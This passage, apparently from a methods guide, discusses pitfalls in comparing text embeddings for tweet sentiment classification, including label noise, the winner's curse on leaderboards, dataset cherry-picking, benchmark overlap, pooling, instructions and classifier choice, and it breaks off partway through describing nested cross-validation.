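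In extreme cases, a high score may be weak evidence that a model captures meaning well. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) asked people to label samples from datasets that researchers use to rank embedding models. On a set of English texts labelled by emotion, two annotators agreed on only 52% of the texts. Their answers matched the official labels 45.8% of the time, far less often than the best models' answers did. In one text, the writer felt like a "noob" when customers made stupid jokes, which could be sadness, anger or surprise. The researchers think the models did better by learning how the official labels tend to be assigned. The sample had at most 48 texts, so the human score has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is too small to explain the gap.

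### Class balance

Some representations cope with a rare class much better than others. In SemEval-Fig, 85% of the tweets are negative. Barreto and colleagues found that TF-IDF with a support vector machine reached 87.23% accuracy on this dataset but only 58.51% macro-F1. A classifier would get roughly these scores if it found 7 of the 47 positive tweets and mislabelled one negative tweet. Static BERTweet had nearly the same accuracy, 87.52%, but a macro-F1 of 75.38%, so it must have found many more of the positive tweets.

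TF-IDF ranked ninth of the 14 static representations on this dataset by accuracy and last by macro-F1. On the film tweets, which are 82% positive, it ranked second by accuracy and last by macro-F1. On a dataset of tweets about celebrities, split evenly between positive and negative, its accuracy was 82.35% and its macro-F1 was 82.33%. A large gap between the two metrics is therefore a sign that a model performs poorly on the rare class.

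Macro-F1 is noisier when a class has few examples. With 47 positive tweets, the margin of error on recall alone can be 14 points. If the top-ranked embedding changes between two imbalanced datasets, the cause may be a real difference in how the embeddings handle rare classes, or chance variation in how a few tweets were classified.

### The winner's curse

Suppose fourteen embeddings each have a true accuracy of 80%, and someone tests them on 359 tweets. One of them will still come first by chance. The highest of fourteen independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.7 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 83.6%. In practice, the embeddings are tested on the same tweets, and their errors partly coincide. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the expected excess falls from 3.6 points to 2.5. This excess is luck and will not carry over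 to new tweets, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for luck in the top score on leaderboards for large language models. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries tested on 500 programming tasks, the method draws 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, ranks all the entries on this smaller set, and calculates how far the winner's score there exceeds the same entry's score on all 500. It averages this excess over 5,000 draws. Because smaller samples exaggerate luck, it multiplies the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, before subtracting it from the top score.

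The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark because the gaps on the leaderboard are partly due to luck, and samples of 500 would give those gaps too much weight. Smaller samples are noisier, so closely matched entries swap ranks about as often as they would on a new set of tasks.

The correction lowered the top score on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point reduction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025. Two entries tied for first, and each had only about a 30% chance of leading in the resampled rankings, compared with 26% for the entry in third place. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 points on one with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50.

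Xu and colleagues tested the method by picking winners on half of each benchmark and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for selective reporting, models that have already seen the test data, or variation between runs. It can also overcorrect when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

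Researchers create a similar bias when they try several settings and report whichever did best on the test set. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this on 2,047 datasets. Choosing the best of ten configurations this way raised the average AUC by 0.040. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) Some of that gain was probably real, because the baseline was a configuration picked at random, and the best of ten usually is a better configuration. This would also explain why the effect was no smaller on large datasets, where luck matters less.

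### The benchmark lottery

Because of both luck and real differences, whoever chooses the datasets has a lot of influence over which model wins. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) made this argument about machine learning as a whole in *The Benchmark Lottery*. They took the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, then a standard set of eight language tasks, and recalculated the ranking for every possible choice of four tasks. The 70 combinations produced six different winners and almost 60 different versions of the top three. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks they examined.

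Many of the 55 models were variations on the same design, so some of the changes at the top of the ranking were probably noise. Dehghani and colleagues did not separate noise from real differences between the models. Either way, a method that loses because of an unlucky choice of tasks may fail to attract further work.

Some recent embedding models continue to rank well when the datasets change. In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) varied both the datasets and the way of combining scores on MTEB, the most widely used embedding benchmark. Only a few models stayed near the top across different kinds of task, and only llama-embed-nemotron-8b did so in all five languages they examined closely. Their classification rankings correlated strongly with the public leaderboard (0.93 to 0.97), while the correlations for grouping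 English documents were between 0.45 and 0.72. The classification result is limited evidence of stability, because most of the languages had too few suitable classification datasets to test the effect of swapping them.

### Choosing datasets after seeing the scores

An author who can choose the datasets freely has an even bigger advantage. If fourteen embeddings are equally good, each has a 1 in 14 chance of coming first on any one dataset. Over 22 independent datasets, each embedding's chance of coming first at least once is 1 − (13/14)²², or 80%. Most of the fourteen developers could therefore find a dataset on which their embedding comes first.

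Authors can change a ranking by choosing which datasets to report. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately worthless method for classifying time series, such as heart traces. The method beat the baseline on all twenty datasets picked from the archive. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared logistic regression with gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, on 66 datasets. Gradient boosting was better on average, but reporting only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression reversed the conclusion. The choice of prompts can also change the ranking. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that any of six embedding models could reach or approach first place if it had its best prompt and its rivals had their worst.

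This can happen unintentionally, when authors use the datasets they know or stop looking once the results are good. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets to measure how much the choice of datasets can affect which method looks best. By selecting four datasets, a common number in that field, an author could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%.

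## Choosing the datasets

A comparison of embeddings supports claims only about the kind of dataset it sampled. The 22 datasets in the tweet study are a sample of all the English tweet datasets that someone might want to classify, whatever the topic, year or labelling rules, so the study can support a claim about which embedding is best for English tweets. Adding more tweet datasets would not show which embedding is best for any short text, because short texts also include product reviews, headlines, chat messages and texts in other languages.

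The way researchers collect texts can also narrow the claim that a result supports. SemEval is a series of contests in which research teams test their systems on the same data. For the 2016 edition, described in *SemEval-2016 Task 4*, the organisers used a list of positive and negative words to find tweets that express sentiment about popular topics. Mozetič and colleagues drew their English tweets from a random 1% of all public tweets. An embedding that recognises emotional words well but implied sentiment poorly could do better on the SemEval tweets than on the random ones.

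### What existing collections contain

Few evaluators assemble their datasets from scratch. Barreto and colleagues reused 22 datasets from an earlier study of theirs, which left them less room to pick datasets that favoured a particular embedding. In *SentiBench*, Ribeiro, Araújo and colleagues (2016) compared 24 ready-made sentiment tools on 18 datasets and found that performance varied considerably between datasets.

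Augustyniak, Woźniak and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Multilingual Corpus of Sentiment Datasets and Multi-faceted Sentiment Classification Benchmark*, were more selective. They found 345 sentiment datasets and kept 79, in 27 languages. (A preliminary version, which Rajda, Augustyniak and colleagues (2022) described in *Assessment of Massively Multilingual Sentiment Classifiers*, kept 80 of 342.)

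MTEB began in 2022 with 58 datasets for several uses of embeddings, such as search, grouping and classification. Its multilingual successor, *MMTEB* (2025), has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. The maintainers build smaller benchmarks from these tasks, including ones for European languages, Indian languages and computer code. The second version of the English benchmark has 41 datasets, eight of them for classification.

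| Collection | Sentiment datasets | Kinds of text | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet study | 22 | Tweets | English |
| SentiBench | 18 | Social media posts, reviews, comments on news | English |
| Multilingual corpus | 79 | 44 social media, 24 reviews, 5 news, 6 other | 27 |
| MTEB (English, version 2) | 2 of 41 | Film reviews, tweets | English |

Tweet sentiment accounts for one of the 41 datasets in MTEB, so a model can rank near the top and still be mediocre at it. Anyone choosing an embedding for tweets should look at the score for that dataset as well as the overall rank. The multilingual benchmark includes more sentiment tasks, such as AfriSenti, a collection of tweets in African languages.

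### Domains and labels

If a claim covers several domains, each domain needs enough datasets to affect the result. Only five of the 79 datasets in the multilingual corpus contain news, so an embedding could fail on all five and still have a good average. Separate scores for each domain would reveal the failure on news.

Domains also need to vary within each language. All the models that Augustyniak and colleagues tested did badly on Portuguese, and all four Portuguese datasets came from social media. The researchers blame the lack of news and reviews, but without Portuguese datasets from other domains, the effect of the language is hard to separate from that of the domain.

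A dataset's labels also limit how widely its results apply. The tweet study used only positive and negative tweets, while Augustyniak and colleagues rejected datasets without a neutral class. In the 2013 test set, 1,640 of the 3,813 tweets (43%) were neutral or objective, according to *SemEval-2014 Task 9*. A classifier in everyday use would have to deal with such tweets, but a two-label dataset leaves them out, so its results apply only to texts already identified as positive or negative.

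To combine datasets with different labelling schemes, the evaluator has to convert their labels. Augustyniak and colleagues treated reviews with one or two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive. They also converted joy to positive and anger to negative, and discarded texts labelled as surprise, which could be either. These decisions are reasonable, but a three-star review often mixes praise and complaint, unlike a tweet that expresses no opinion.

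### Size and class balance

Requiring a minimum number of rows is an easy way to exclude noisy datasets. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables that contain both text and numbers, requires at least 500. The same rule would remove the irony, sarcasm, Aisopos, SemEval-Fig and Sentiment140 datasets from the tweet study.

The size of the rarest class matters as much as the total. The multilingual corpus includes 645 posts from a Polish political forum, of which only 2%, or about 13, are positive. With three labels, those 13 posts determine a third of the macro-F1, and ten-fold cross-validation leaves one or two of them in each fold. A minimum size for the rarest class would exclude datasets like this one, which pass a 500-text minimum.

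Very small datasets can also be worth keeping. The 500-text rule would remove five datasets from the tweet study, including the three devoted to irony, sarcasm and other figurative language, so the ranking would barely reflect how well embeddings handle figurative tweets. One compromise is to report small datasets separately, because in an average rank over all the datasets, 65 ironic tweets count as much as the 12,216 tweets of SemEval-2016.

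Very large datasets cause a different problem, because evaluators often use only a sample to save computing time. Augustyniak and colleagues found that one random sample lowered the scores of all their models by up to four points. Evaluators should therefore test every embedding on the same sample, and preferably on several shared samples.

### Language and label quality

Models differ more in some languages than in others. After fine-tuning, the models in the multilingual study performed almost equally well on Spanish but differed by up to 32 points on Latvian. A comparison limited to Spanish would suggest that the choice of model hardly matters. The Latvian result is also limited, since it comes from a single dataset of 5,790 tweets about food.

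Augustyniak and colleagues rejected datasets whose labels came from emojis or another classifier, and datasets that did not explain how they were labelled. They then gave each remaining text a quality score, the probability that a trained classifier assigns to the text's official label. More than 40% of the texts scored 0.6 or lower. Some of these labels are probably wrong, but a low score can also mean the text is hard to classify. Deleting all low-scoring texts would make the datasets easier and could favour embeddings that resemble the model used to compute the scores.

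Agreement between annotators is a safer guide because it does not depend on a model. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Sentiment Classifiers* (2020) uses the tweets from Mozetič and colleagues but drops the Spanish and Albanian datasets, where annotators often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier labels. Augustyniak and colleagues kept both. The Spanish dataset's 191,412 tweets make up 46% of the Spanish texts in their corpus, and the Albanian dataset is their only one in that language. Dropping a dataset with bad labels can therefore remove a language from the evaluation. Keeping or dropping it is defensible if the evaluators decide before they see the scores.

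Differences in label quality also make it risky to merge small datasets into a larger one. Mozetič and colleagues first combined tweets in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian, which are closely related languages. One very consistent annotator had labelled all the Croatian and Bosnian tweets, while the Serbian labels were much less reliable. Separate classifiers for the three languages did better than the joint one, so the researchers published three datasets.

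### Licences and versions

Other researchers can check a comparison only if they can get the data. *SemEval-2013 Task 2* released its datasets under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Users must accept conditions and share their contact details to download the corpus from the *Massive Multilingual Sentiment Corpora (MMS)* page. Many older tweet datasets contain only ID numbers, so each team has to download the tweets itself and can't get any that their writers have deleted. Two teams using the same dataset can therefore have different texts.

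*Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua et al., 2025) describes how the benchmark's maintainers deal with such changes. Each result comes with the exact versions of the dataset, the model and the evaluation code. When someone finds duplicates or wrong labels in a dataset, the maintainers issue a new version so that old and new scores do not get mixed up. They have also stopped copying scores from developers' own model pages and require developers to submit results to a public repository, where others can examine them. During this change, they could not reproduce the scores of some models, including the BGE family, until their software added the short prefixes those models expect before a text.

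### Datasets that repeat one another

Several datasets from one source may add little information. Three research projects supplied 28 of the 79 datasets in the multilingual corpus, with 15 from Mozetič and colleagues, seven from another collection of tweets and six from a set of Amazon reviews. An embedding that suits Amazon reviews could gain an advantage on all six of those datasets.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the gap between two embeddings varies across datasets with variance σ², and that the gaps on any two of the chosen datasets have a correlation of r. The average gap over n datasets then has the variance

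σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

With m unrelated datasets, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance for n correlated datasets gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). For 22 datasets with a correlation of only 0.1, m is 22/3.1, so they would reduce the variance only as much as about seven unrelated datasets.

Datasets may also share texts. The SemEval sets need checking for this because the organisers reissued old tweets. In 2014 they released the 2013 tweets again for training and development, and in 2016 they did the same with the data from 2013 to 2015, alongside new tweets. A file called "SemEval-2016" could therefore contain all of SemEval-2013 or none of it, depending on who compiled it.

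The tweet study includes SemEval sets from 2013 and 2016, and their sizes are not enough to tell whether they overlap. The study used only part of the 2013 edition, 4,378 of its 8,216 positive or negative tweets. The scores make it unlikely that the 2016 set, which is almost three times as large, contains all of the 2013 set. Emo2Vec beat static RoBERTa by 4.2 points on SemEval-2013 but trailed it by 3.7 on SemEval-2016. If the larger set contained the smaller one and Emo2Vec kept its lead on those tweets, it would have to trail by about eight points on the rest. Only a comparison of the tweets themselves could rule out a partial overlap.

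Two editions of SemEval have similar collection methods and labelling rules even if they share no tweets, so it makes sense to report how the overall ranking changes when all editions in a series count as one dataset.

### Training on the benchmark's own sources

Many MTEB datasets come with training texts, and developers train their models on them, which gives those models an advantage on the same datasets. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, trained models on 31 public datasets, including the IMDB film reviews and the tweet sentiment dataset that are in MTEB. This is not cheating, because the test texts remain unseen, but a model trained this way has already learned the source's topics, style and labelling rules. Comparing its frozen features with those of other models therefore partly means comparing a fine-tuned model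 with frozen ones.

MTEB's maintainers measure this with a zero-shot score:

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on ÷ all benchmark datasets)

For example, e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a score of 95% on the English benchmark, which corresponds to training on two of the 41 datasets (1 − 2/41 = 0.95). Zhang and colleagues report separate averages for familiar and unfamiliar datasets, which imply that their models had trained on the sources of 23 of the 41 and would score 44%.

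A model's overall z can be misleading for a particular use. For the two English sentiment datasets, the models from Zhang and colleagues would have a z of zero, because they had trained on both. Someone comparing embeddings for sentiment should therefore calculate z over the sentiment datasets only. The formula also doesn't count training on closely related datasets, such as a translation of a benchmark dataset or another year of the same series. Chung and colleagues call z a coarse estimate.

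The score also depends on developers disclosing what they trained on. At first, the MTEB leaderboard showed only models with a score of 100% or with unknown training data. This hid models whose developers disclosed training on even one benchmark dataset but kept those whose developers disclosed nothing. Users objected that this punished honesty. The maintainers dropped the strict filter and now provide the training information as context for the scores.

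### Private test sets

Private datasets offer some protection even when developers don't disclose their training data, because developers cannot train on texts they have never had. RTEB, a benchmark for search in fields such as law, finance and healthcare, has both open and closed datasets. If a model's score drops much more than its rivals' scores from the open sets to the closed ones, the model was probably tuned to the open sets. A drop alone is weak evidence, because the closed sets may be harder.

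Results on the open part of RTEB suggest that a familiar benchmark can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues compared one of their models with BGE-en-ICL, an earlier model trained on nearly the same data. The two scored almost the same on MTEB's ten English search datasets, with 55.0 and 55.1 points. On 16 open RTEB datasets, which neither had trained on, the newer model scored 60.5 and BGE-en-ICL scored 56.5. However, the two were built from different language models, and RTEB includes computer code and several languages, so familiarity with MTEB may not explain the difference.

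RTEB does not test sentiment. The closest equivalent is a set of 3,911 Polish and English texts that Augustyniak and colleagues had labelled for their own use, by three annotators each. For five of their eleven models, the table compares macro-F1 on this set with the average over the public datasets. "Frozen" means that a linear classifier was trained on the model's features without updating the model itself.

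| Model | Public, frozen (%) | Private, frozen (%) | Public, fine-tuned (%) | Private, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 55 | 61 | 62 | 65 |
| LaBSE | 54 | 61 | 62 | 69 |
| XLM-R | 51 | 55 | 61 | 70 |
| mUSE-dist | 50 | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| mBERT | 45 | 43 | 56 | 57 |

With frozen features, XLM-R was one point ahead of mUSE-dist on the public datasets and five points behind it on the private one. After fine-tuning, MPNet was slightly ahead of XLM-R on the public datasets and five points behind it on the private one. The private results come from only one dataset, however, and although MPNet, LaBSE and XLM-R were the most promising models overall, none was significantly better than all the others.

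### How many datasets are enough

One way to find out is to rank the same models on two separate groups of datasets and measure how well the rankings agree. Kendall's tau does this by looking at every pair of models:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in opposite order ÷ all pairs)

Four embeddings form six pairs. If two rankings order only one of those pairs differently, tau is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.

STRABLE tested 445 combinations of text encoder and prediction method, and repeatedly compared their rankings on two groups of tables with none in common. With 54 tables in each group, the average tau was 0.86, which means that 7% of pairs changed order. By extrapolation, two groups of 108 tables would reach about 0.90. STRABLE also estimated a tau of 0.93 between the ranking from 108 tables and one from an unlimited supply of similar tables. This is higher because a ranking from unlimited tables has no sampling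 error.

These numbers do not carry over directly to tweets. Half of the entries in a typical STRABLE text column have 17 characters or fewer, and many are names, codes or categories. Only five of the 108 tables consist mainly of free text. The ranking on the third of tables with the fewest words per entry was almost unrelated to the ranking on the third with the most (tau = 0.09). The six food tables, which include product reviews, also produced an unusual ranking. A ranking that is stable for a large benchmark's own mixture of data can therefore be poor for a particular kind of text.

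Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, took the scores of 31 text embedding models on 57 MTEB datasets and looked for small subsets of the datasets that would reproduce the full ranking. Their target was a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (another measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 is perfect). The typical successful selection method needed five or six datasets to reach this on average, and 12 to reach it reliably. It took 17 to reliably keep the models within an average of 1.5 places of their positions in the full ranking.

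These numbers are probably optimistic for someone comparing similar embeddings. The full ranking included the selected datasets, which raises the agreement. The models also dated from 2022 or earlier and varied widely in quality, so many pairs were easy to rank.

Preserving the overall ranking of models is also easier than identifying the best one. One of the best methods chose datasets that were as different from one another as possible, based on short descriptions. Averaged over subsets of two to 20 datasets, it reached a Spearman correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for random choice. But it was worse than random choice at identifying the best model, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.44 compared with 0.64. This measure is 1 when the best model comes first and 0.5 when it comes second.

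Evaluators can run the test from STRABLE on their own results. With 22 datasets, they would randomly split them into two groups of 11, calculate tau, repeat this many times, and then do the same with smaller groups. If tau rises steeply as the groups grow, more datasets would help. Datasets from one series should go into the same group, because their similarities would otherwise make the ranking look more stable than it is.

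## Extracting the vectors and choosing the classifiers

The same model can give many different vectors for the same tweet, depending on which layers the evaluator reads, how the evaluator combines the token vectors and, for many current models, which instruction comes before the text. The evaluator must also choose a classifier and its settings. Any of these choices can change which embedding ranks first.

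### Layers

Looking up vectors in a static table takes very little computing power, so it suits devices that cannot run a whole language model. Barreto and colleagues tested static versions of BERT, RoBERTa and BERTweet partly for this reason. Static vectors can be much less accurate, though, and BERTweet rose from last place to first when the whole model was run.

The full models' vectors of 3,072 numbers came from the last four layers. Using the final layer alone is simpler, but it is often not the best layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models, including BERT and Llama 3, on 32 MTEB tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, and the average gain ranged from 2 to 16 points. They suggest that the final layer can become too specialised in the model's training task, such as predicting the next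 word. With many layers to compare, one would often beat the final layer by luck alone, but luck is unlikely to explain why the average over all 32 tasks also peaked before the final layer.

The final layer is a safer choice for models trained to produce embeddings. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), their scores usually peak in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. In *ReverseEOL* (2026), the second-to-last layer gave the best or nearly the best results on sentence similarity for three general language models with about seven billion parameters each. It therefore makes sense to use the output that an embedding model's developers specify, but to try several layers of a general language model and choose one using only the training data.

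### Pooling

Pooling turns the token vectors into one vector for the whole text. Here is what four methods do with the invented vectors for "This phone is sick" from the first example:

| Method | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average the tokens | (−0.1, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Max | Take the highest value in each position | (0.3, 0.6, 0.4) |
| Last token | Keep only "sick" | (−0.8, 0.4, 0.4) |
| Attention | Weighted average with learned weights, here 0.7 for "sick" and 0.1 for each other token | (−0.52, 0.36, 0.28) |

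Last-token pooling makes more sense for models like Llama than for static vectors. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can contain information from the whole text. With static vectors, last-token pooling would ignore every word but the last.

*The Hidden States Cookbook* (Bogachov, Letov and Zhao, 2026) compared the four methods on a small Llama model, lightly fine-tuned to recognise what customers want. Mean pooling came last on both datasets, between 2.1 and 6.5 points behind the best method. Last-token pooling was best on clean queries. On queries with added greetings and small talk, attention pooling was best, but by less than 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

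Mean pooling beat attention pooling in *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), the paper on the development of that model. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), mean pooling beat last-token pooling by 0.011 F1 on one dataset and lost by 0.015 on another, using a larger Llama model. In all three papers, the model was trained along with the pooling method, so the results do not show which method is best for frozen features. The safest choice for frozen features is the method the developers used in training, since they optimised the model to put the text's meaning into that vector.

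### Cleaning the text

Barreto and colleagues lowercased every tweet, which may have slightly reduced BERTweet's performance. Its vocabulary includes "Awww" with a capital letter, and that token cannot occur in lowercased text.

Reusens, Stevens and colleagues cleaned the text differently for different methods in *Evaluating Text Classification*. For older methods such as TF-IDF, they removed punctuation, digits and very common words, and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. Neural networks got the raw text because they can use the details. This gives each method suitable input, but a difference in scores may come from the cleaning rather than the methods. Removing common words is risky for sentiment tasks because many standard lists of them include "not".

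### Scale and vector length

Multiplying every number in an embedding by ten adds no information, but it can change a classifier's accuracy. Logistic regression normally adds a penalty for large weights to avoid overfitting. If one embedding's numbers are ten times smaller than another's, the classifier's weights must be ten times larger to give the same predictions. The penalty is based on squared weights, so it becomes a hundred times larger. To avoid this, the evaluator standardises the vectors by subtracting the mean at each position and dividing by the standard deviation, both calculated from the training texts only.

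Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) raised this problem in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, when the leading models included InferSent and USE, which are now obsolete. They standardised the vectors from nine encoders and then scaled each vector to the same length. On a sentence similarity test without a classifier, the correlation between averaged GloVe vectors and human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.62, while USE, the leader before standardisation, stayed at 0.70. The gains were much smaller with trained classifiers, but some encoders still changed rank. Eger and colleagues therefore recommended treating standardisation as a setting to tune for each encoder and task.

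They also objected to comparing embeddings of very different lengths and recommended using equal or similar lengths instead. InferSent's vectors had 4,096 numbers and averaged GloVe vectors had 300, and longer vectors tended to score higher with logistic regression, although each extra number helped less. When they trained longer word2vec vectors, USE and another encoder, Sent2Vec, had little or no advantage over averaged word2vec at the same length.

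That advice is better suited to research into training methods than to choosing a model. A user who can store 4,096 numbers per text benefits from all of them, regardless of why they help. One solution is to report scores for the full-length embeddings and again after compressing them all to a common length, with the compression fitted on the training texts.

Long vectors can also work well on small datasets. In the tweet study, logistic regression on the contextual vectors fits 3,073 parameters, and each training set from the irony dataset has about 58 tweets. Contextual BERT with logistic regression was still the most accurate of the 85 embedding-classifier pairs on that dataset.

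### Instructions

Many current embedding models take a short instruction before the text, such as "Classify the sentiment of this tweet:". The model processes both together, so changing the instruction changes the vector.

The researchers behind *One prompt is not enough* tested six open models, each with up to 600 million parameters, on eleven English tasks. Three of the tasks were classification, and the rest were search, sentence similarity and grouping documents. Large language models wrote 38 to 45 suitable instructions per task, averaging about eight words. These were the lowest and highest scores on film reviews from IMDB:

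| Model | Worst instruction (%) | Best instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KaLM mini v2.5 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 89.4 | 95.4 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| BGE-large | 79.8 | 93.5 |
| BGE-small | 78.0 | 91.7 |
| BGE-base | 82.9 | 91.4 |

E5 ranked third, within a point of the leader, with the best instructions and last by three points with the worst. Its score on tweet sentiment ranged from 48.5% to 64.5%. The most extreme results came from search tasks. When the task was to find arguments about controversial questions, BGE-small scored 57.6% with its default instruction and 0.9% with another. Most instructions made much less difference, and a model's scores on a task typically had a standard deviation of 2% to 6% of their mean.

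A default instruction can make a model look worse than it is. The default for the BGE models is to represent the text for searching passages, and the benchmark used it even for tweet sentiment. On that task, BGE-base scored 41.7% with the default, the lowest of all the instructions tested, and 51.8% with "Label this example:". More often, however, the published score was above the median across instructions.

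MTEB lets developers set their own instructions, so a developer could try forty and submit the best. The paper gives two different estimates of how much this would help a model whose rivals kept their defaults. According to its text, BGE-large would rise from fifth to third. But when the researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks and instructions, BGE-large's mean rank barely changed, from 4.05 to 3.90, while BGE-small's improved from 5.6 to 4.2. No BGE model displaced KaLM or Qwen3 from the top two this way. To reach first place, a BGE model also needed its rivals to use their worst instructions.

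To avoid this problem, evaluators can run every model with the same set of instructions and report the median and range. They can also use the training data to pick one instruction per model, as long as every model gets the same number of candidates. Both options take more compute than trying several classifiers, because each new instruction requires running all the texts through the model again.

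### Why one classifier is not enough

In 2019, researchers usually compared sentence embeddings by training logistic regression on each, reasoning that with a simple classifier the results would depend mostly on the embedding. Eger and colleagues replied that many users would choose a more powerful classifier, which might change the ranking. They had little evidence at the time, and recommended reporting results for at least logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

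The tweet study provides much more evidence. The table shows where each static representation ranked among the 14 by accuracy over the 22 datasets, in order of vector length:

| Representation | Length | Logistic regression | SVM | MLP | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSWE | 50 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Emo2Vec | 100 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| GloVe-TWT | 200 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
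| DeepMoji | 256 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| EWE | 300 | 3 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| fastText | 300 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| GloVe-WP | 300 | 7 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| w2v-GN | 300 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| w2v-Edin | 400 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| w2v-Araque | 500 | 11 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Static BERT | 768 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 11 |
| Static BERTweet | 768 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Static RoBERTa | 768 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 9 |
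| TF-IDF | Size of vocabulary | 6 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 13 |

Static RoBERTa ranks first with three classifiers but second to last with random forest. Emo2Vec ranks first with both tree-based classifiers but tenth with the MLP. A researcher who had used only random forest would have recommended Emo2Vec and dismissed static RoBERTa, even after testing on all 22 datasets.

These ranks do not measure how well each classifier did. Random forest was the worst of the five on average, for both static and contextual representations, so Emo2Vec's first place with it is useful mainly to people who have to use a random forest. Adding up the ranks from all five classifiers would give random forest as much weight as the SVM.

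Some embeddings outperform others regardless of the classifier. Contextual BERTweet outperformed contextual BERT and RoBERTa with all five classifiers. In Ciani and colleagues' study of emotion, the leading models on Reddit comments, including EmbeddingGemma, ranked highest with every kind of predictor.

### How classifiers use the numbers

Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in a vector, so it can combine many weak clues. Suppose a vector has 100 independent numbers, each averaging 0.1 for positive tweets and −0.1 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A rule based on the sign of one number is right 54% of the time. The sum of all 100 numbers has a mean of 10 for positive tweets and −10 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 10, so a rule based on its sign is right 84% of the time.

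A decision tree splits the tweets on one number at a time. It might first separate them by whether the 12th number is above 0.3, then split each group on another number. Each split leaves fewer tweets for the next, and about six rounds of halving reduce 58 training tweets to groups of one. Random forest and XGBoost recover some of the lost information by combining many trees, but no single tree can efficiently add up a hundred weak clues. An MLP calculates many weighted sums and passes each through a simple curve, so it can combine weak clues and also learn patterns that a single sum would miss. SVMs also use all the numbers at once, through either a weighted sum or the distances between whole vectors.

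*Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* uses these differences between classifiers to investigate the embedding. Logistic regression tests whether straight boundaries can separate the classes, while random forest and XGBoost test whether more flexible boundaries separate them better.

The same explanation may apply to the tweet results. With random forest, the three shortest embeddings took the first three places and the three longest took the last three. Perhaps the long vectors spread information about sentiment over hundreds of numbers, while the short ones hold most of it in a few. This is conjecture, because length is not the only difference. Emo2Vec and SSWE were also trained on sentiment or emotion. One test would be to rotate the vectors at random, which mixes the numbers together without changing any distances. Logistic regression with the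 usual penalty would score the same as before. If Emo2Vec lost its advantage with random forest, that would support the explanation.

The results for logistic regression are harder to explain. Eger and colleagues warned that it favours long vectors, but four of the five longest embeddings in the table ranked in the last four places with this classifier, while the fifth, static RoBERTa, ranked first. One possible cause is the scale of the embeddings' values. Static BERT ranked 13th with logistic regression but third with the MLP and fourth with the SVM, as one might expect if its values were small and the penalty on large weights reduced its accuracy. The study describes no standardisation and did not test this explanation.

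Even the same pairing of representation and classifier can do well in one study and badly in another. TF-IDF with random forest ranked fifth of 14 on the tweets. In *Word Embedding Techniques for Classification of Star Ratings* (2025), with random forest, TF-IDF had the lowest F1 of any representation on every dataset and at every sample size.

### Tuning each classifier

Keeping most settings at their defaults, as Barreto and colleagues did, saves tuning time and prevents evaluators from favouring one embedding through careful tuning, but the defaults may suit some embeddings better than others. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026), which concerns embeddings of networks instead of text, tuned the classifiers separately for every combination of embedding method, dataset and vector length.

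For logistic regression, the main setting is C, and a higher C means a weaker penalty on large weights. Reusens and colleagues tried seven values from 0.001 to 1,000. Trying all seven on the test tweets and reporting the best would inflate the score. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing C within the training data. On Sentiment140, which has 359 tweets, it works like this:

1. Divide the tweets into ten folds and set one aside, usually 36 tweets. The other 323 are for training.
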